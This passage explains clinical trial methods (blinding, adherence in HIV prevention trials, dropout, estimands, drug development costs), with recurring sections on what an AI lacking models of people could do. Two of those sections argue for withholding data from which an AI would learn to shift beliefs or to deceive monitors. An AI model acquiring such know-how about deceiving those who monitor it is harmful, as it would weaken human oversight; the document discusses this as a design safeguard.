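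Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2014) avoided much of the problem of comparing different trials by collecting 12 trials that had each randomly assigned patients to a blinded or an unblinded part of the same study. Without blinding, the benefit measured from patients' reports was 0.56 standard deviations larger, a difference slightly greater than the drug's effect in the knee example. However, ten of the trials tested acupuncture, and the difference was much smaller in the other two, so the figure may not apply to pills.

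Other evidence also varies by treatment and outcome. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* covered 224 trials in dentistry and oral health, and found that effects were 0.19 standard deviations larger when neither patients nor assessors were blinded. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that the odds ratios for reported side effects were about 32% lower when participants were not blinded. SAMSON might suggest the opposite, since patients who know they are taking a drug can blame it for their symptoms. Perhaps patients who know they have the new drug, and want it to work, play down its side effects.

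In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) searched for all such comparisons published up to May 2022 and described the evidence on bias as inconsistent. An average over many treatments is also a poor guide to any one trial, because blinding probably matters little when the endpoint is death and a good deal when hopeful patients rate their own pain.

### Expectation and an AI without models of people

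Expectation affects a trial's result most when patients report the endpoint. It can also affect the safety data in a trial whose endpoint is a blood test.

Much of blinding doesn't require predicting behavior. An AI without models of people could design a coating that hides a drug's taste, generate the code list, and calculate regression to the mean from repeated pain scores. It could also find by simulation that choosing sites with low placebo responses makes a useless drug look good. It would have trouble predicting which side effects patients will notice and what they will conclude from them, or explaining why patients at one clinic improve so much on placebo. People would have to write the instructions for patient training and the script that staff follow when they describe the drug.

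Average scores for each group reveal little about how people think, but daily ratings combined with patients' guesses about their treatment reveal much more. Recordings of what staff told patients would also show which words made patients feel better or worse. An AI that learned from those recordings would be learning how to change people's beliefs, so its designers should not give it the recordings, even though the recordings could help explain a failed pain trial.

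## Getting participants to take the drug

Even a perfectly blinded trial can't show the effect of a drug that participants don't take. *Medication non-adherence* (Kardas, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) cites a World Health Organization report from two decades earlier, which estimated that half of patients don't take long-term treatments as prescribed. Trials have this problem too. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) cites a review of 100 trials in leading medical journals, 98 of which reported some departure from the assigned treatment. Those departures can include changes made by doctors as well as pills skipped by patients.

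Skipped doses hide a drug's benefits and can hide its harms. They may also lead a company to set the dose too high. If patients in a trial take only half their pills, the dose that seems right on average may be too much for a patient who later takes them all. Kardas and colleagues report that 20 to 33% of drugs approved since the 1980s later had their dose changed, and 60 to 80% of those changes were reductions. Skipped pills may explain only some of these reductions, since doctors can learn of a drug's harms in other ways.

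### How researchers measure adherence

Researchers have four common ways to find out whether participants take a drug:

| Measure | What it records | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What the participant says | Poor memory, wish to please the staff |
| Pill count | Pills missing from the returned bottle | Participants can throw pills away or give them to others |
| Electronic cap | The time of each opening | Participants can open the bottle without swallowing anything, or take out several pills at once |
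| Drug level in blood | Drug that the body absorbed recently | Participants can take a dose just before a visit; the placebo group has no drug to detect |

Self-reports and pill counts greatly overstated adherence in FEM-PrEP, a trial of a daily pill to prevent HIV in 2,120 women in Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania. The trial found no protection. Agot, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of Self-Report and Pill-Count Measures of Adherence*, compared the adherence records with stored blood from 150 women in the drug group. Although interviewers had told participants that nobody expected perfect adherence, the women reported taking pills on at least six of the previous seven days at 95% of visits. Blood tests supported only 38% of those reports. They supported 26% of the pill counts that suggested at most one missed day in four weeks, though the researchers checked these against a stricter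 standard that covered the whole period.

Blood plasma tests can miss long gaps in pill-taking. Tenofovir, one of the two drugs in the pill, has a half-life in plasma of about nine hours, so less than 1% remains after three days. A woman who skips her pills for weeks and takes them again just before her appointment can therefore look as if she had been taking them all along. To catch this, Agot and colleagues also measured a form of the drug inside blood cells that has a half-life of more than three days.

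To estimate how many pills someone took from the drug level in their blood, researchers need to compare it with levels from people whose doses they watched. *Adherence thresholds for emtricitabine-tenofovir disoproxil fumarate preexposure prophylaxis against HIV acquisition* describes such a study in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned women to two, four or seven doses a week for eight weeks, observed the dosing, and measured drug levels every week.

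### The dilution rule

Suppose a share *a* of the drug group takes the drug and benefits by δ on average, while the rest take none and get no benefit. Randomization gives the placebo group about the same share of people who would have taken the drug. Between the would-be takers in the two groups, the average difference is δ. Between the others there is no difference, because none of them had the drug. For the whole groups, then,

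measured effect = a × δ + (1 − a) × 0 = aδ

The required sample size is proportional to 1/δ², so replacing δ with aδ multiplies it by 1/a². In the knee trial, where the drug lowers pain by one point in people who take it, the result is:

| Share who take the drug | Measured effect | Growth in sample size | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 point | 1 | 63 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 2.0 | 128 |
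| 50% | 0.50 | 4.0 | 251 |
| 34% | 0.34 | 8.7 | 543 |

The rule assumes that nobody in the placebo group gets the drug from elsewhere, that the researchers have final scores for everyone, and that the scatter in the scores stays the same. The last assumption is nearly true in the knee trial. If half the drug group improves by a point and half doesn't, its variance rises only from 4 to 4.25.

A more doubtful assumption is that each person takes either all the pills or none. According to *Facilitators of Adherence to the Study Pill in the FEM-PrEP Clinical Trial*, 23% of the women whose blood the researchers tested rarely or never took the pill, but drug levels rose and fell over time in 60%. Someone who takes half the doses may get most of the benefit of a drug that stays in the body long, but very little from one that leaves quickly.

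For rare events such as infections, the rule can underestimate how many participants a trial needs. Suppose 5% of a placebo group would catch HIV during a trial, and a drug prevents 90% of infections in people who take it. With full adherence, the trial needs about 200 people per group for 80% power. If 34% take the drug, it needs about 2,700 per group, which is 13 times as many, while the rule gives nearly nine times. The difference arises because lower adherence leads to more infections in the drug group, which adds chance variation.

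### VOICE

The VOICE trial enrolled 5,029 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe between 2009 and 2012. *Tenofovir-Based Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women* (Marrazzo, Ramjee and colleagues, 2015) reports the main results. The researchers randomly assigned each woman to one of five daily products: tenofovir tablets, tablets of Truvada (tenofovir plus a second drug, emtricitabine), placebo tablets, a vaginal gel containing tenofovir, or a placebo gel. The tenofovir and Truvada tablets differed in size and shade of blue. To preserve the blinding, every woman in the tablet groups had to take two tablets a day, one of each appearance, at least one of which was a placebo.

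None of the products protected the women. The Microbicide Trials Network, which ran the trial, gives these figures:

| Product | Women | HIV infections |
|---|---|---|
| Truvada tablets | 994 | 61 |
| Tenofovir tablets | 1,002 | 60 |
| Placebo tablets | 1,008 | 60 |
| Tenofovir gel | 1,003 | 61 |
| Placebo gel | 1,000 | 70 |

The trial stopped testing tenofovir tablets and gel early because they had no prospect of showing a benefit. In the main analysis of the tablets, which ended when sites began telling participants about this decision, there were 52 infections on tenofovir and 35 on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch reports a 49% higher infection rate on tenofovir (P = 0.07), so the apparent harm could be due to chance.

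During the trial, adherence looked excellent. More than 90% of the women stayed in the trial, and reported use was also above 90%. *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures* (van der Straten, Brown and colleagues, 2016) later compared these reports with drug levels in a random sample of 472 women who had received active products. Of those on tablets, 69% had no sign of use in the past week. Only 4% had admitted this to an interviewer, and 6% to a computer, which spared them the embarrassment of telling a person. Counts of returned tablets identified 8% as poor users. A statistical model that combined all three measures was little better than chance at identifying who had taken the tablets.

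If a third of the women had taken Truvada steadily and it had prevented 90% of their infections, the Truvada group should have had about 42 infections instead of 61. A trial of this size would have had slightly less than an even chance of detecting that reduction. But VOICE found no reduction, so either chance hid the drug's effect or few women took it regularly enough to be protected. Van der Straten and colleagues counted a woman as a user if she showed signs of even one dose in the past week, and they note that this threshold does not indicate protection.

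### Why the women came back but left the pills

Researchers later interviewed 171 former participants. *Understanding women's motivations to participate in MTN-003/VOICE* (Katz, Mensch and colleagues, 2019) reports that most had joined for free health care and regular HIV tests. Many suspected their partners had other partners and were relieved by each monthly negative result. One woman whose gel made her itch stayed for the medical treatment. Others felt they were keeping their commitment by attending the visits, even when they weren't using the product.

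High retention was therefore a poor sign of adherence, because the women got something they valued from visits but only an uncertain benefit from the tablets. *PrEP uptake, persistence, adherence, and effect of retrospective drug level feedback* lists reasons for low use in VOICE and FEM-PrEP, including the possibility that the pill was a placebo, doubts about an unproven drug, and fear of side effects or a partner's reaction. *ARV-based HIV prevention for women* adds that some women in FEM-PrEP disliked taking pills or thought they were unlikely to catch HIV.

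Blinding made adherence harder in VOICE because it doubled the number of tablets and gave every woman a reason to wonder whether hers contained any drug. A trial without blinding would have avoided both problems, but women who knew they had a protective drug might have used condoms less.

The women also had reasons to misreport. They didn't want to look like bad participants, feared the consequences, or wanted to avoid extra counseling, and they found they could easily get away with it. Katz and colleagues note that women spoke more openly after interviewers showed them their drug levels. Few said they joined for money, though they may have been reluctant to tell researchers that.

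There is good evidence that the pills work when people take them. *Rethinking HIV prevention to prepare for oral PrEP implementation* describes four other trials in which tenofovir-based pills reduced infections by up to 75%. In one that included African women, the pills reduced infections among women by about 70% overall and by about 90% when tenofovir was detectable in their blood. But the 90% figure covers only women who took their pills, and they may differ from other women in ways that also affect their health.

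### The Coronary Drug Project

The classic example of this problem is the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs in 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack. One of the drugs was clofibrate, which lowers blood fats. Over five years, 20.0% of the men on clofibrate died, compared with 20.9% on placebo, so the drug did little or nothing to prevent deaths. The Coronary Drug Project Research Group (1980) then divided the men by whether they had taken at least 80% of their pills:

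| Five-year mortality | Clofibrate | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Took at least 80% of pills | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| Took less than 80% | 24.6% | 28.3% |

The death rate was 39% lower among men who took clofibrate faithfully than among those who didn't, but it was also 47% lower among men who took placebo faithfully than among those who didn't. The inert pills can't have caused that difference, so the difference within the clofibrate group doesn't show that the drug saved lives. Men who took their pills were probably healthier to begin with, or took better care of themselves, and men whose health was failing may have stopped taking them.

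Other trials show the same pattern. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites a study in which women who took less than 80% of their placebo pills had twice the rate of hip fractures and a 56% higher death rate. Another study linked taking placebo faithfully to fewer car and workplace accidents. Poor health might explain some of this, but the link to accidents suggests that people who are generally careful are also more likely to take their pills as directed.

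Comparing good adherers on clofibrate with good adherers on placebo happens to give the right answer here, 15.0% against 15.1%, but it fails when the two treatments give people different reasons to stop taking them, as with the painkiller that made frail patients nauseous.

Better statistical methods can remove much of the bias if the researchers have recorded enough about the participants. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, report that their earlier re-analysis of the placebo group reduced the survival gap between good and poor adherers from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5 by adjusting for the men's health and habits at the start and for changes during the trial. Their newer estimates range from −0.7 to 4.5 points, but the margins of error are roughly ten points either way, so a substantial gap could remain. They warn that using the placebo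 group to check the method assumes that placebo has no effect of its own, which is less plausible for pain than for death.

Randomization also lets researchers work backward from the diluted effect to the effect in those who took the drug. If a trial measures half a point of pain relief and half the drug group took the drug, the effect in that half was 0.5 / 0.5, or one point. This doesn't give an underpowered trial more power, because the division enlarges the margin of error by the same factor as the effect.

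People who miss a treatment may also differ in risk from those who receive it. Dodd and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin A supplements for children in 450 Indonesian villages, where the distribution system failed to reach 20% of the children who should have received them. Intention-to-treat analysis showed about 40% fewer deaths. If the missed children had faced the same risk as the others, the reduction in deaths among those reached would have been about 50%. But the estimate was more than 70%, which implies that the missed children were at much higher risk.

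### Two injections a year

None of these methods would have protected the women in VOICE, who needed a drug they didn't have to remember to take every day. Gilead's lenacapavir binds to the capsid, the protein shell around the virus's genes, and disrupts several stages of infection. Sanaullah, Hasan and Abid (2025), in *FDA-Approved HIV-1 Capsid Inhibition With Lenacapavir*, say the drug is long-acting because it works at extremely low concentrations, the body clears it slowly, and an injection under the skin releases it gradually. These properties allow one dose every six months.

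Bekker, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Twice-Yearly Lenacapavir or Daily F/TAF for HIV Prevention in Cisgender Women*, tested lenacapavir injections in PURPOSE 1, a trial whose main analysis covered 5,338 girls and young women in South Africa and Uganda. The comparison groups took one of two daily pills, either F/TDF, the same combination as Truvada, or F/TAF, a newer version. The trial used a double-dummy design, so every participant received both injections and pills.

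| Treatment | Participants | HIV infections | Infections per 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenacapavir injections | 2,134 | 0 | 0 |
| Daily F/TAF | 2,136 | 39 | 2.02 |
| Daily F/TDF | 1,068 | 16 | 1.69 |

Neither pill was clearly better than no drug when compared with the estimated HIV infection rate among people screened for the trial, which was 2.41 per 100 person-years. Most of the women whose blood the researchers tested had taken few pills, and they took fewer as time went on. *Lenacapavir in the Treatment and Prevention of HIV-1 Infection* reports that 34 of the 37 infections in the F/TAF group occurred in participants with low or undetectable drug levels.

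The women on lenacapavir were assigned at random, so many of them presumably skipped their daily tablets too. But their tablets were placebos and the active drug was already under their skin, so the missed tablets that ruined the result for the pills had almost no effect on the result for the injection.

A second trial, PURPOSE 2, gave lenacapavir or daily F/TDF pills to men and gender-diverse people in seven countries. The pills seem to have worked fairly well, with 0.93 infections per 100 person-years compared with an estimated 2.37 without treatment. *Recent Developments in HIV Antivirals* reports that pill adherence was 82% after two months and 62% after a year, and suggests that this may explain the better result than in the first trial. Biology may also have contributed. Tenofovir reaches lower concentrations in vaginal than in rectal tissue, so missed doses could be riskier for women.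 Lenacapavir worked better than the pills, with two infections among 2,183 participants.

### What the injection left to people

Lenacapavir still requires people to turn up. They take starter tablets on the day of the first injection and again the next day, then return every six months for an HIV test and another injection. *Clinical Recommendation for the Use of Injectable Lenacapavir as HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis* (Patel, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) advises weekly tablets for anyone who expects to be at least two weeks late. After a person stops the injections, the drug stays in the body for many months at levels too low to protect them, and HIV caught during that time could become resistant to it.

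Injections also have side effects that pills don't. In PURPOSE 1, 68.8% of the lenacapavir group had reactions at the injection site, compared with 34.9% of those who had placebo injections. Some developed lumps under the skin, which lasted a median of 350 days. Only four women stopped because of such reactions, but a participant with a lasting lump could have guessed that she was getting lenacapavir.

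Patel and colleagues report two infections in the lenacapavir group that researchers found after the main analysis. One woman had stopped the injections, and her drug level had fallen below the protective range.

The newest results come from the trial's extension, in which participants knew they were receiving lenacapavir. Kiwanuka and colleagues report in *Abstracts From AIDS 2026, the 26th International AIDS Conference* (2026) that 4,206 of 4,417 eligible participants chose the injections. None caught HIV while receiving them over the next 52 weeks, and 96% of injections were on time. Among women who had previously been on the pills, the infection rate fell from almost 2 per 100 person-years to zero. These women had stayed in the trial and chosen to continue, so other users may be less likely to get their injections on time.

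Routine care can be much less successful. Another abstract from the conference describes 696 young women and sex workers in Zambia who had started cabotegravir, an HIV prevention drug injected every two months. Of these, 427 stopped. Lenacapavir should be easier because it requires two visits a year instead of six, and Orkin, Ghosn and colleagues report in *Abstract Supplement HIV Glasgow 8–11 November 2026* that people in Britain and France were more likely to continue with it than with daily pills.

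### What an AI without models of people could contribute

The result of a trial of daily pills depends heavily on participants' behavior. With an injection every six months, the only behavior the result depends on is whether participants attend a few appointments.

An AI without human models could apply the dilution rule and estimate from blood levels how many pills people had taken. Predicting *a* before a trial is harder, because it requires understanding why people would want a new product. VOICE's planners would have needed to foresee that women might value the clinic visits and distrust the tablets. Adjusting for adherence afterward also requires someone to think of why people might stop taking the drug and record those reasons during the trial.

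The AI could contribute most by designing the drug. Keeping its concentration above a set level for 26 weeks after one injection is a chemistry problem. People would still have to recognize that daily pills were the obstacle and judge whether patients would accept a lump under the skin instead.

A single person's drug levels over time can reveal habits, such as taking pills just before a visit. The most sensitive records pair those levels with what the person told staff, because they show who lies and which lies go unnoticed. Van der Straten and colleagues used such records to look for traits that predict over-reporting, and found it more common among women in the tablet groups who were unmarried or very worried about HIV. These findings could help researchers design better trials, but an AI would also learn from them how people deceive those who monitor them. Its designers should therefore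 give it only the average drug levels for each group.

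## Keeping participants in the trial and handling missing data

A participant who stops taking the drug can still come to the clinic for measurements, but one who leaves the trial gives the researchers no further data. This distinction is central to the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. Researchers have to decide which effect they want to estimate when people stop the drug, and they have to make assumptions about the missing measurements when people leave.

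### How many stop and how many leave

Many more people stop treatment than leave the trial. In STEP 5, a two-year trial of the obesity drug semaglutide in 304 participants, 92.8% completed the trial but only 79.9% were still on treatment at the end, according to *Two-year effects of semaglutide in adults with overweight or obesity*. Of the 61 people no longer on treatment, at least 29 were still weighed at week 104.

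People on placebo and people on the drug often stop for different reasons. *Instrumental Variable Methods to Target Hypothetical Estimands With Longitudinal Repeated Measures Data* reports that by week 68 of STEP 1, about 31% of the placebo group had stopped treatment at least once, compared with 26% of the semaglutide group. Someone who loses no weight may guess that the injections are placebo and stop. Side effects, however, lead more people to stop the drug than the placebo. In a trial of retatrutide, a newer obesity drug from Eli Lilly, 11.3% of people on the top dose stopped because of side effects, compared with 4.9% on placebo, according to Live Well News' *Top-dose retatrutide cut body weight 25% over 80 weeks* (2026).

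Dropout rates can be higher in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease usually caused by smoking. In TORCH, a three-year trial of inhalers, 44% of the placebo group and 34% of the main treatment group withdrew. Researchers can often still find out whether patients who withdrew are alive. *Reduced All-Cause Mortality in the ETHOS Trial of Budesonide/Glycopyrrolate/Formoterol* reports that this information was missing for 384 of 8,509 patients (4.5%) at the end of ETHOS, a more recent one-year COPD trial. The researchers later traced some of these patients.

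### How dropout distorts a comparison

Suppose the knee trial has 100 patients per group and the drug lowers everyone's pain by one point. On placebo, 75 patients would finish with an average score of 5 and the other 25, who have worse arthritis, with an average of 9. On the drug, those averages would be 4 and 8.

| Who leaves | Placebo average | Drug average | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
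| Nobody | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| The 25 worst-off placebo patients | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Those 25, and 10 of the 25 worst-off drug patients | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| The 25 worst-off patients in both groups | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the drug works as well as before but appears useless, because the placebo patients who most needed it have dropped out. In the last row, the same kinds of people drop out of both groups, and the benefit reappears.

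This bias can occur even when dropout rates are equal. If the 25 worst-off patients leave the placebo group because of pain, and 25 patients leave the drug group because of dizziness unrelated to their pain, each group loses a quarter of its patients. Those who remain average 5.0 in both groups, so the drug appears to have no benefit.

A company that expects a quarter of patients to leave a trial can enroll 84 per group instead of 63 and still have 63 at the end. This restores the trial's power if the people who leave resemble those who stay. If they differ, the results can be biased, and enrolling more people with the same pattern of dropout makes the estimate more precise without reducing the bias.

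A liver fat study that began with 98 people in an earlier retatrutide trial shows how quickly researchers can lose data. *Retatrutide as a Unimolecular GIP/GLP-1/Glucagon Receptor Tri-Agonist* (Mateescu, Capraru and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58% of the placebo group completed the study, compared with 77 to 90% in the groups on the drug. The researchers had usable scans for 78.6% of participants at week 24 but only 43.9% at week 48. Liver fat had fallen by 86% on the top dose by week 48, but Mateescu and colleagues warn that this figure may be too optimistic because it comes from people who stayed on treatment.

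### Three assumptions about missing data

Statisticians distinguish three ways in which data can go missing:

- **Missing completely at random:** The chance that a score is missing has nothing to do with the patient's health or treatment. A flood might close a clinic for a week, for example.
- **Missing at random:** The chance depends on things the researchers recorded, such as the assigned treatment and earlier pain scores. Among patients with the same records, it doesn't depend on the score nobody saw.
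- **Missing not at random:** Even among patients with the same records, the chance depends on the unseen score. Patients might leave because their pain has become worse since the last visit.

Researchers can sometimes rule out the first assumption, for instance by showing that people who left had worse scores beforehand. But they can't use the trial's data to choose between the other two. Suppose 20 placebo patients all rate their pain 7 at week 8. Twelve of them stay and average 7 again at week 12, and eight leave. If the scores are missing at random, the eight would also have averaged 7. If they left because their pain had risen to 9, the week 12 average for all 20 would be 7.8. The recorded scores are the same in both cases, so researchers would need the missing scores to know which is true.

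With an older method, last observation carried forward, researchers avoided the choice by using each person's last recorded value. In a weight-loss trial, someone who lost 10 kg, stopped the drug at week 20 and left would count as 10 kg lighter at week 68, although people tend to regain weight after they stop. *Estimating and reporting treatment effects in clinical trials for weight management* notes that experts no longer recommend methods based on carrying values forward, because the underlying assumption is often implausible.

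Researchers can instead vary the assumption and see when the conclusion changes, which is called a tipping point analysis. In the second row of the knee example, 75 placebo patients remain with an average of 5. If *m* is the average score that the 25 missing patients would have had, then

placebo average = 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × m

The drug group averages 5, so the drug's benefit is 0.25 × (m − 5). With a standard deviation of 2, this benefit is statistically significant only if *m* is above about 7.2. A researcher who thinks the 25 patients dropped out in severe pain will find a value that high plausible, while one who thinks they moved house won't.

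### Reducing the amount of missing data

Having few missing scores is better than having a clever method for filling them in. Dodd and colleagues point out that people who stop treatment often leave the trial at the same time, because they receive the drug and give their data at the same visit. Investigators can separate stopping treatment from leaving the trial by asking people who stop the drug to keep coming for measurements.

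Their data can also help account for the people who do leave. *Tirzepatide after intensive lifestyle intervention in adults with overweight or obesity* describes a trial of another Lilly drug in which researchers could fill in missing weights using data from people in the same group who had stopped treatment but still came to the clinic. This is more believable than treating the people who left like those who stayed on the drug, but it still assumes that they resemble the people who kept coming to the clinic.

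ICH recommends planning to record why data are missing, since a patient listed as "lost to follow-up" may have stopped taking a drug because it wasn't working. It also warns against doing too much to keep participants on treatment, because if a trial uses support that isn't available in ordinary care, its results may not apply there.

### Choosing which effect to estimate

An estimand is an exact description of the treatment effect a trial is meant to estimate. ICH wants researchers to define it before they design the trial. They have to specify the treatments, the patients, the endpoint and the measure used to compare groups, such as a difference in averages. They also have to decide how to handle intercurrent events, which happen after treatment begins and affect what a measurement means or whether it can exist. Examples are stopping the drug, adding another drug and dying. Leaving the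 trial doesn't count as an intercurrent event, because it doesn't change the question the researchers want to answer.

ICH describes five strategies for these events. Suppose a patient in an 80-week obesity trial stops the drug at week 30 because of nausea:

| Strategy | How the analysis treats this patient |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Uses the patient's weight at week 80, although the patient is off the drug |
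| Hypothetical | Estimates what the patient would have weighed at week 80 without stopping |
| Composite | Counts stopping as part of the outcome, for example as a treatment failure |
| While on treatment | Uses the patient's weight up to week 30 |
| Principal stratum | Leaves the patient out if the question concerns only people who could tolerate the drug |

The last strategy is difficult because a fair comparison requires identifying the people in the placebo group who would have tolerated the drug, and nobody can observe who they are.

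The choice of strategy changed the estimated weight loss in TRIUMPH-1, the retatrutide trial with the side-effect figures above, which enrolled 2,339 adults with obesity but without diabetes. What Lilly calls the efficacy estimand follows the hypothetical strategy and estimates what would have happened if everyone had stayed on treatment. Under it, people on the top dose lost 28.3% of their weight. Under the treatment-regimen estimand, which follows the treatment policy strategy, they lost 25.0%. Someone who starts at 105 kg would lose about 30 kg under the first estimate and about 26 kg under the second. *Ozempic Rival Delivers 25% Weight Loss at Highest Dose* (Öz, 2026) reported the lower figure.

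At 4 mg, the lowest of the three doses, the two figures were much closer (19.0% and 17.6%). Only 4.1% of that group stopped because of side effects, compared with 11.3% on the top dose, so one would expect a smaller gap.

The higher figure helps a patient who already knows they tolerate the drug, and the lower one helps an insurer deciding whether to pay for it. The weight-management paper recommends reporting both. ICH is more skeptical of hypothetical questions about people who stop taking the drug because of side effects, since being unable to tolerate a drug is a bad result. The treatment policy figure usually needs fewer assumptions if researchers keep measuring people after they stop.

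But the treatment policy strategy can give a confusing answer when people switch to other effective drugs. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* gives the example of PIONEER-1, a trial of semaglutide in type 2 diabetes. In the placebo group, 19.7% of people used other glucose-lowering drugs, compared with only 4.0 to 9.1% in the semaglutide groups. An analysis that ignores this compares semaglutide with a mixture of placebo and other diabetes drugs.

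### Deaths in TORCH

The TORCH trial shows that behavior can affect a count of deaths, even though death is hard to misreport. *Salmeterol and Fluticasone Propionate and Survival in Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* (Calverley, Anderson and colleagues, 2007) reports the trial, which compared four inhalers in 6,112 patients over three years. One contained salmeterol, which relaxes the airways, one contained the steroid fluticasone, one contained both, and one was a placebo.

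| | Placebo | Salmeterol | Fluticasone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,524 | 1,521 | 1,534 | 1,533 |
| Withdrew | 44.2% | 36.9% | 38.3% | 34.1% |
| Withdrew because treatment wasn't working | 103 | 63 | 45 | 33 |
| Died within three years | 15.2% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 12.6% |

In the main comparison, the combination reduced the risk of death by 17.5% relative to placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from a 31.9% reduction to a 0.2% increase. The P value was 0.052, just above the usual limit of 0.05. It would have been 0.04 without an adjustment for two earlier looks at the data.

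The researchers knew whether 6,111 of the 6,112 patients were alive after three years, so missing data can't explain why the result narrowly missed statistical significance. But patients who withdrew could take any treatment they liked, including the drugs under test. Calverley and colleagues thought the combination probably saved lives but that the trial had too little power to show it. They pointed to this switching and to a death rate on placebo below the 17% they had planned for.

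Switching to other drugs could have hidden part of the combination's benefit. If a share *b* of the placebo group gets an equally effective drug elsewhere, the dilution rule becomes (a − b)δ. The paper's figures for time on treatment imply that patients spent roughly 85% of their time alive on the combination and 77% on placebo. In the extreme case, everyone who stopped placebo switched at once to something as good as the combination, and everyone who stopped the combination took nothing. Then *a* is 0.85, *b* is 0.23, and the observed reduction of 2.6 percentage points implies a true reduction of about 4.2, close to the 4.3 the trial was designed to detect. The actual dilution was probably smaller, since people who stopped the combination could also take other drugs. However, those who stopped were sicker than average, so their choices may have affected more deaths than their share of the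 time suggests.

*Bias due to withdrawal in long-term randomised trials in COPD* (Vestbo, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) reports that patients who withdrew often then used the drugs under test. They also had worse lung function and more flare-ups than those who stayed, so the remaining group was increasingly healthy. Between the first and last six months, the yearly rate of flare-ups fell from 6.8 to 0.9 on placebo and from 3.0 to 0.8 on the combination, and the gap between the groups almost disappeared, much as in the knee example. The early rates are far above the trial's overall rates of 1.13 and 0.85, perhaps because a patient who had one flare-up and left after a month counts as having twelve a year.

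Suissa and Ernst (2011), in *Mega trials in COPD*, accept the death counts as a valid intention-to-treat result but interpret them differently. When they compared everyone who received salmeterol, alone or in the combination, with everyone who didn't, deaths were 17% lower (P = 0.004). The same comparison for fluticasone showed no effect. They argue that the combination's benefit came from salmeterol, and that the original analysis missed this by using only half of the patients. But they did their analysis after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than its P value suggests.

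They also object to the placebo group, because nearly 60% of its patients had to give up inhalers containing a steroid, a long-acting airway-relaxing drug or both when they entered the trial. For these patients, TORCH compared continuing treatment with stopping it. Losing their treatment may also help explain why so many patients left the placebo group early.

Researchers disagree about what to do with data from people who have stopped treatment. In *Methods for therapeutic trials in COPD*, Keene, Vestbo and colleagues argue that including flare-ups after patients switch to effective drugs can mask a real benefit. Suissa and Ernst argue that leaving out those flare-ups creates bias, and they cite a good example from trials of inhaled steroids. Seven trials before TORCH stopped following patients when they stopped treatment, and together showed 27% fewer deaths with inhaled steroids. TORCH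 followed everyone and found no such benefit from fluticasone, an inhaled steroid.

A later trial, SUMMIT, did not settle whether this type of combination saves lives. *Inhaled Corticosteroids in Subjects with Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* reports 12% fewer deaths on the combination than on placebo in that trial, a difference that could again be due to chance (P = 0.137). TORCH gives a fairly reliable estimate of what happens when doctors assign patients to the combination and let them switch later. It can't show how many deaths the combination would prevent if everyone kept taking it and nobody on placebo switched.

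### Missing data and an AI without models of people

Even a result based on deaths depends on behavior if patients can switch treatments. Much of the analysis still doesn't require predicting what people will do. An AI without models of people could fill in missing scores under each assumption, calculate both retatrutide figures, and find the tipping point in the knee trial. It could also estimate a new trial's dropout rate from the rates in similar trials.

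The AI would have no good way to decide whether an average of 7.2 is plausible for the 25 patients who left. That depends on whether they left because they were in too much pain to travel, had lost faith in the pills, or had found a new job. The AI could report the result for every value of *m*, and people who know the patients and clinics could then judge which values are plausible.

The number of withdrawals in each group reveals little about how people think, but clinic notes may record what a patient complained of before leaving and what a nurse said to persuade another to stay. People can use those notes to choose a range for *m* and give the AI only the range.

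## How much of the cost and failure lies in the clinical stage

Skipped pills, slow enrollment and placebo responses affect drug trials, but how much they matter depends on how much of a drug's cost and risk comes from the trials. Researchers have fairly good estimates of what trials cost and how often they fail. Nobody has measured how many of the failures come from behavior, but the evidence rules out some extreme answers.

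### How researchers estimate the cost of a drug

Companies rarely publish what they spend on a particular drug, so outsiders have to estimate it. The consulting firm Deloitte divides the total research spending of the 20 biggest drug companies by the number of drugs they bring to market. For 2024 this gave $2.23 billion per drug, according to Swissinfo's *Why drugs are becoming more expensive to develop*. The figure rises in years with few new drugs, even if spending stays the same.

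Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, based their estimate on costs per patient from databases of contracts between drug companies and the clinics that run their trials. They multiplied these costs by the usual number of patients per trial and trials per drug. A phase 3 trial has 630 patients on average, at about $53,000 each, and a drug typically needs two or three such trials, so phase 3 costs $89.3 million. *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a US government report, explains the same model in more detail.

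In this model, a drug that passes every stage costs $172.7 million in 2018 dollars, including studies after approval. But companies also pay for the drugs that fail. To include them, the researchers divide the cost of each stage by the probability that a drug entering it will win approval:

expected cost of a stage = cost of the stage / probability of approval from that stage

For phase 3, dividing $89.3 million by 0.578 gives about $154 million per approved drug. Adding the cost of failures raises the total to $515.8 million.

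The last adjustment is for time. Money spent on a drug today could have earned a return elsewhere, and the researchers assume a return of 11% a year above inflation. With continuous compounding, a dollar spent *t* years before approval counts as e^(0.11*t*) dollars, so a dollar spent five years before approval counts as $1.73. The resulting total, $879.3 million, is the expected capitalized cost. The table shows how the adjustments affect each stage, with the last column calculated from the report's formula:

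| Stage | Cost per candidate | Chance of approval | Expected cost per approval | Expected capitalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | $11.8 million | 8.5% | $139 million | $354 million |
| Phase 1 | $7.1 million | 12.5% | $57 million | $111 million |
| Phase 2 | $21.0 million | 20.8% | $101 million | $164 million |
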